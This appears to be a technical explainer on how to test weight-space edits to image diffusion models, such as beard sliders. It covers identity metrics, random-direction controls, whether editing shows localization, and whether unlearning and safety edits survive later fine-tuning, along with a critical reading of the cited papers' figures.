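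For most attributes, STGAN's edits even brought the failure rate below 25 per cent, such as 18 per cent for paler skin. One likely reason is that some comparisons paired an edited picture with its original photograph, which has the same pose and lighting. Comparing edited and unedited pictures generated from the same starting noise gives a similar advantage, so separate reference photographs make a stricter test. Photographs of one person with and without a real beard would show how far the score should fall when only the beard changes.

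In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) asked 78 people which of two edited faces looked more like the original. FaceNet, the network used for the weights2weights identity scores, matched their choices in about 70 per cent of cases. ArcFace and LPIPS matched them in about 75 per cent, and the similarity of CLIP's image vectors in about 79 per cent. The researchers' own measure, trained on such judgments, reached 87 per cent.

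But people were judging resemblance, and their choices depended strongly on hair length and facial proportions. A face-recognition network should still recognise somebody after a haircut, so some of the mismatch between FaceNet's results and people's choices may be desirable. Huang and colleagues also left out cases where people disagreed with each other, which are probably the hardest for any measure.

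A measure becomes less trustworthy once training has optimised it. According to *LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged face pictures, training with an ArcFace-based loss improved the ArcFace result but harmed the pictures in other ways. Anyone who trains a slider with CLIP should therefore check the slider with a different network or by eye.

### Control directions

Almost any large weight change will alter a face, and some will add beards by accident. The owner can measure how often this happens by applying 20 random directions, each with the same length as the beard edit in every layer. If the beard direction were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of adding more beards than all the others. The random directions also provide a baseline for side effects. If they change grey hair by at most 4 points either way, the 13-point change in the example is specific to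 the beard direction.

Comparing an edit with noise of equal length is still not a fair test, because noise spread over all of an adapter's parameters ruins faces quickly, as the noise tests on adapters showed. Even a poor direction would preserve identity better. For weights2weights, stricter controls are random mixtures of the principal components, or a direction fitted in the usual way to shuffled beard labels. For a slider, the equivalent control is another slider trained with the same settings on an unrelated pair of prompts.

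To check whether the beard direction is specific to beards, the owner also applies directions for age, smiling and glasses, and counts how often each attribute appears after each edit. If the age and beard directions add as many beards as each other and the same amount of grey hair, they may be nearly the same direction.

### Why a working edit doesn't locate the attribute

If the beard direction passes these checks, moving along it causes beards to appear, but the model may also store information about beards elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a paper on language models, notes that a successful edit at one place doesn't show that this place was necessary or the best one to edit.

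In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthful answers in the language model Alpaca-7B. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which combine information from different words. An earlier method selected the 16 heads whose activations best predicted whether an answer was true. Adding a simple direction at those heads worked much better than doing so at 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

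Random heads did about as well as the selected ones once each set had the best edit that training could find. Of 24 randomly chosen heads edited one at a time, five each matched fine-tuning across the whole model. The first comparison was misleading because the simple directions it used at the random heads were poor. A control edit should therefore be optimised as much as the edit it is compared with.

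The same could be true of beards in an image model, though Wang and Veitch did not test one. A slider in cross-attention and another in self-attention might each add a beard. To test whether a direction is necessary for drawing beards, the owner can remove the adapter's component along it and prompt for "a bearded [V] man". The model will probably still draw a beard, since the base model learned beards elsewhere. Whether a direction is necessary matters most to someone who wants to remove a face or a style, because an edit that stops it from appearing may leave other ways of producing it.

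*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) shows that further training can bring back an erased concept. After an erasure method had stopped Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing the actor Jennifer Aniston, fine-tuning the model on pictures of other, randomly selected celebrities brought her likeness back.

### Whether edits survive later fine-tuning

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem more broadly in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* and concluded that edits generally do not persist. They used UCE, which changes attention matrices, to balance the genders shown for different professions or to remove unsafe content. They used ReFACT, which changes the text encoder, for edits such as making "telephone" produce a smartphone.

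The models were Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1-Schnell, although not every method ran on each. After editing the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on 1,220 pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or a LoRA variant called DoRA. They also tested DreamBooth on 30 subjects with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The design includes a model with only the edit, one with only the fine-tuning, one with both, and one with neither, so the edit's effect can be compared with and without fine-tuning. For unsafe content on Stable Diffusion 1.4, people judged pictures generated from 50 prompts labelled unsafe. The model's safety filter replaced some pictures with black ones, which the table lists as blocked.

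| Fine-tuning | Edited first | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| None | Yes | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Full | No | 29 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Full | Yes | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| LoRA | No | 26 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| LoRA | Yes | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| DoRA | No | 34 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| DoRA | Yes | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The counts of unsafe pictures support the researchers' conclusion. The edit reduced the number of unsafe pictures by eight without fine-tuning, but by only three with LoRA, one with DoRA and none with full fine-tuning. The counts of safe pictures suggest otherwise, since the edit increased them by eight without fine-tuning, ten with full fine-tuning, five with LoRA and eight with DoRA. The two measures give different results because some pictures were blocked. If blocked pictures count as unsafe, the edit reduced the unsafe total from 18 to 9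 without fine-tuning, from 18 to 8 with full fine-tuning and from 16 to 5 with DoRA. With LoRA, the total fell only from 18 to 15, so by this count LoRA was the only method that undid most of the edit.

On FLUX the filter blocked nothing, and the loss is clearer. The edit reduced unsafe pictures from 11 to 3 without fine-tuning, but only from 9 to 7 with it. He and colleagues also report that 12 of the 43 safe pictures changed category, which cannot be right. That would leave 31 safe pictures, and the other seven could raise the total to at most 38, but the table lists 40.

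The gender results are hard to interpret because the paper describes the same numbers both as a gender ratio and as a distance from an equal split. The edited model's values are close to 0.5, so they are probably ratios. If so, the average distance from an equal split was 29 points in the base model and 5 after the edit. Fine-tuning the edited model raised the distance to between 10 and 14 points, so at least half of the correction remained. Models fine-tuned without the edit were 21 to 29 points from an equal split.

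The paper instead reports the absolute difference between the edited model before and after fine-tuning, which averaged 0.115 for three of the four methods. This counts a shift from 0.58 to 0.43 as a loss, although both are about equally far from 0.5. Chance also contributes. With 30 pictures per profession, the number the paper gives, two samples from one balanced model would differ by about 0.10 on average. (A ratio of 0.98, which appears in the table, is impossible with 30 pictures, so the actual number may have been larger.)

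ReFACT's edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4 still worked in 75 to 84 per cent of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA or DoRA, as measured with CLIP. On SDXL they worked in only 17 to 49 per cent of cases, but they had already worked less well there before fine-tuning.

DreamBooth appeared to preserve the edits best, but He and colleagues describe it as learning a new word while all the model's weights stay frozen, which is how Textual Inversion works. This kind of training cannot undo an edit to the weights, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary DreamBooth. They also describe LoRA and DoRA inconsistently, as training only the text encoder in one passage and as leaving it frozen in another.

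The results show that later fine-tuning can weaken an edit, though less consistently than the paper's conclusion suggests. The researchers did not test sliders or weights2weights directions. An owner who trains an edited adapter further can first measure how far the new training moved it along the edit direction $n$:

$$c=\frac{n\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{edit}})}{\lVert n\rVert^2}$$

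If the edit strength was 1 and $c=-0.4$, the training reversed 40 per cent of the movement along $n$. A value near zero is less informative because changes in other directions can also weaken the beard. The owner therefore still has to regenerate the test pictures.
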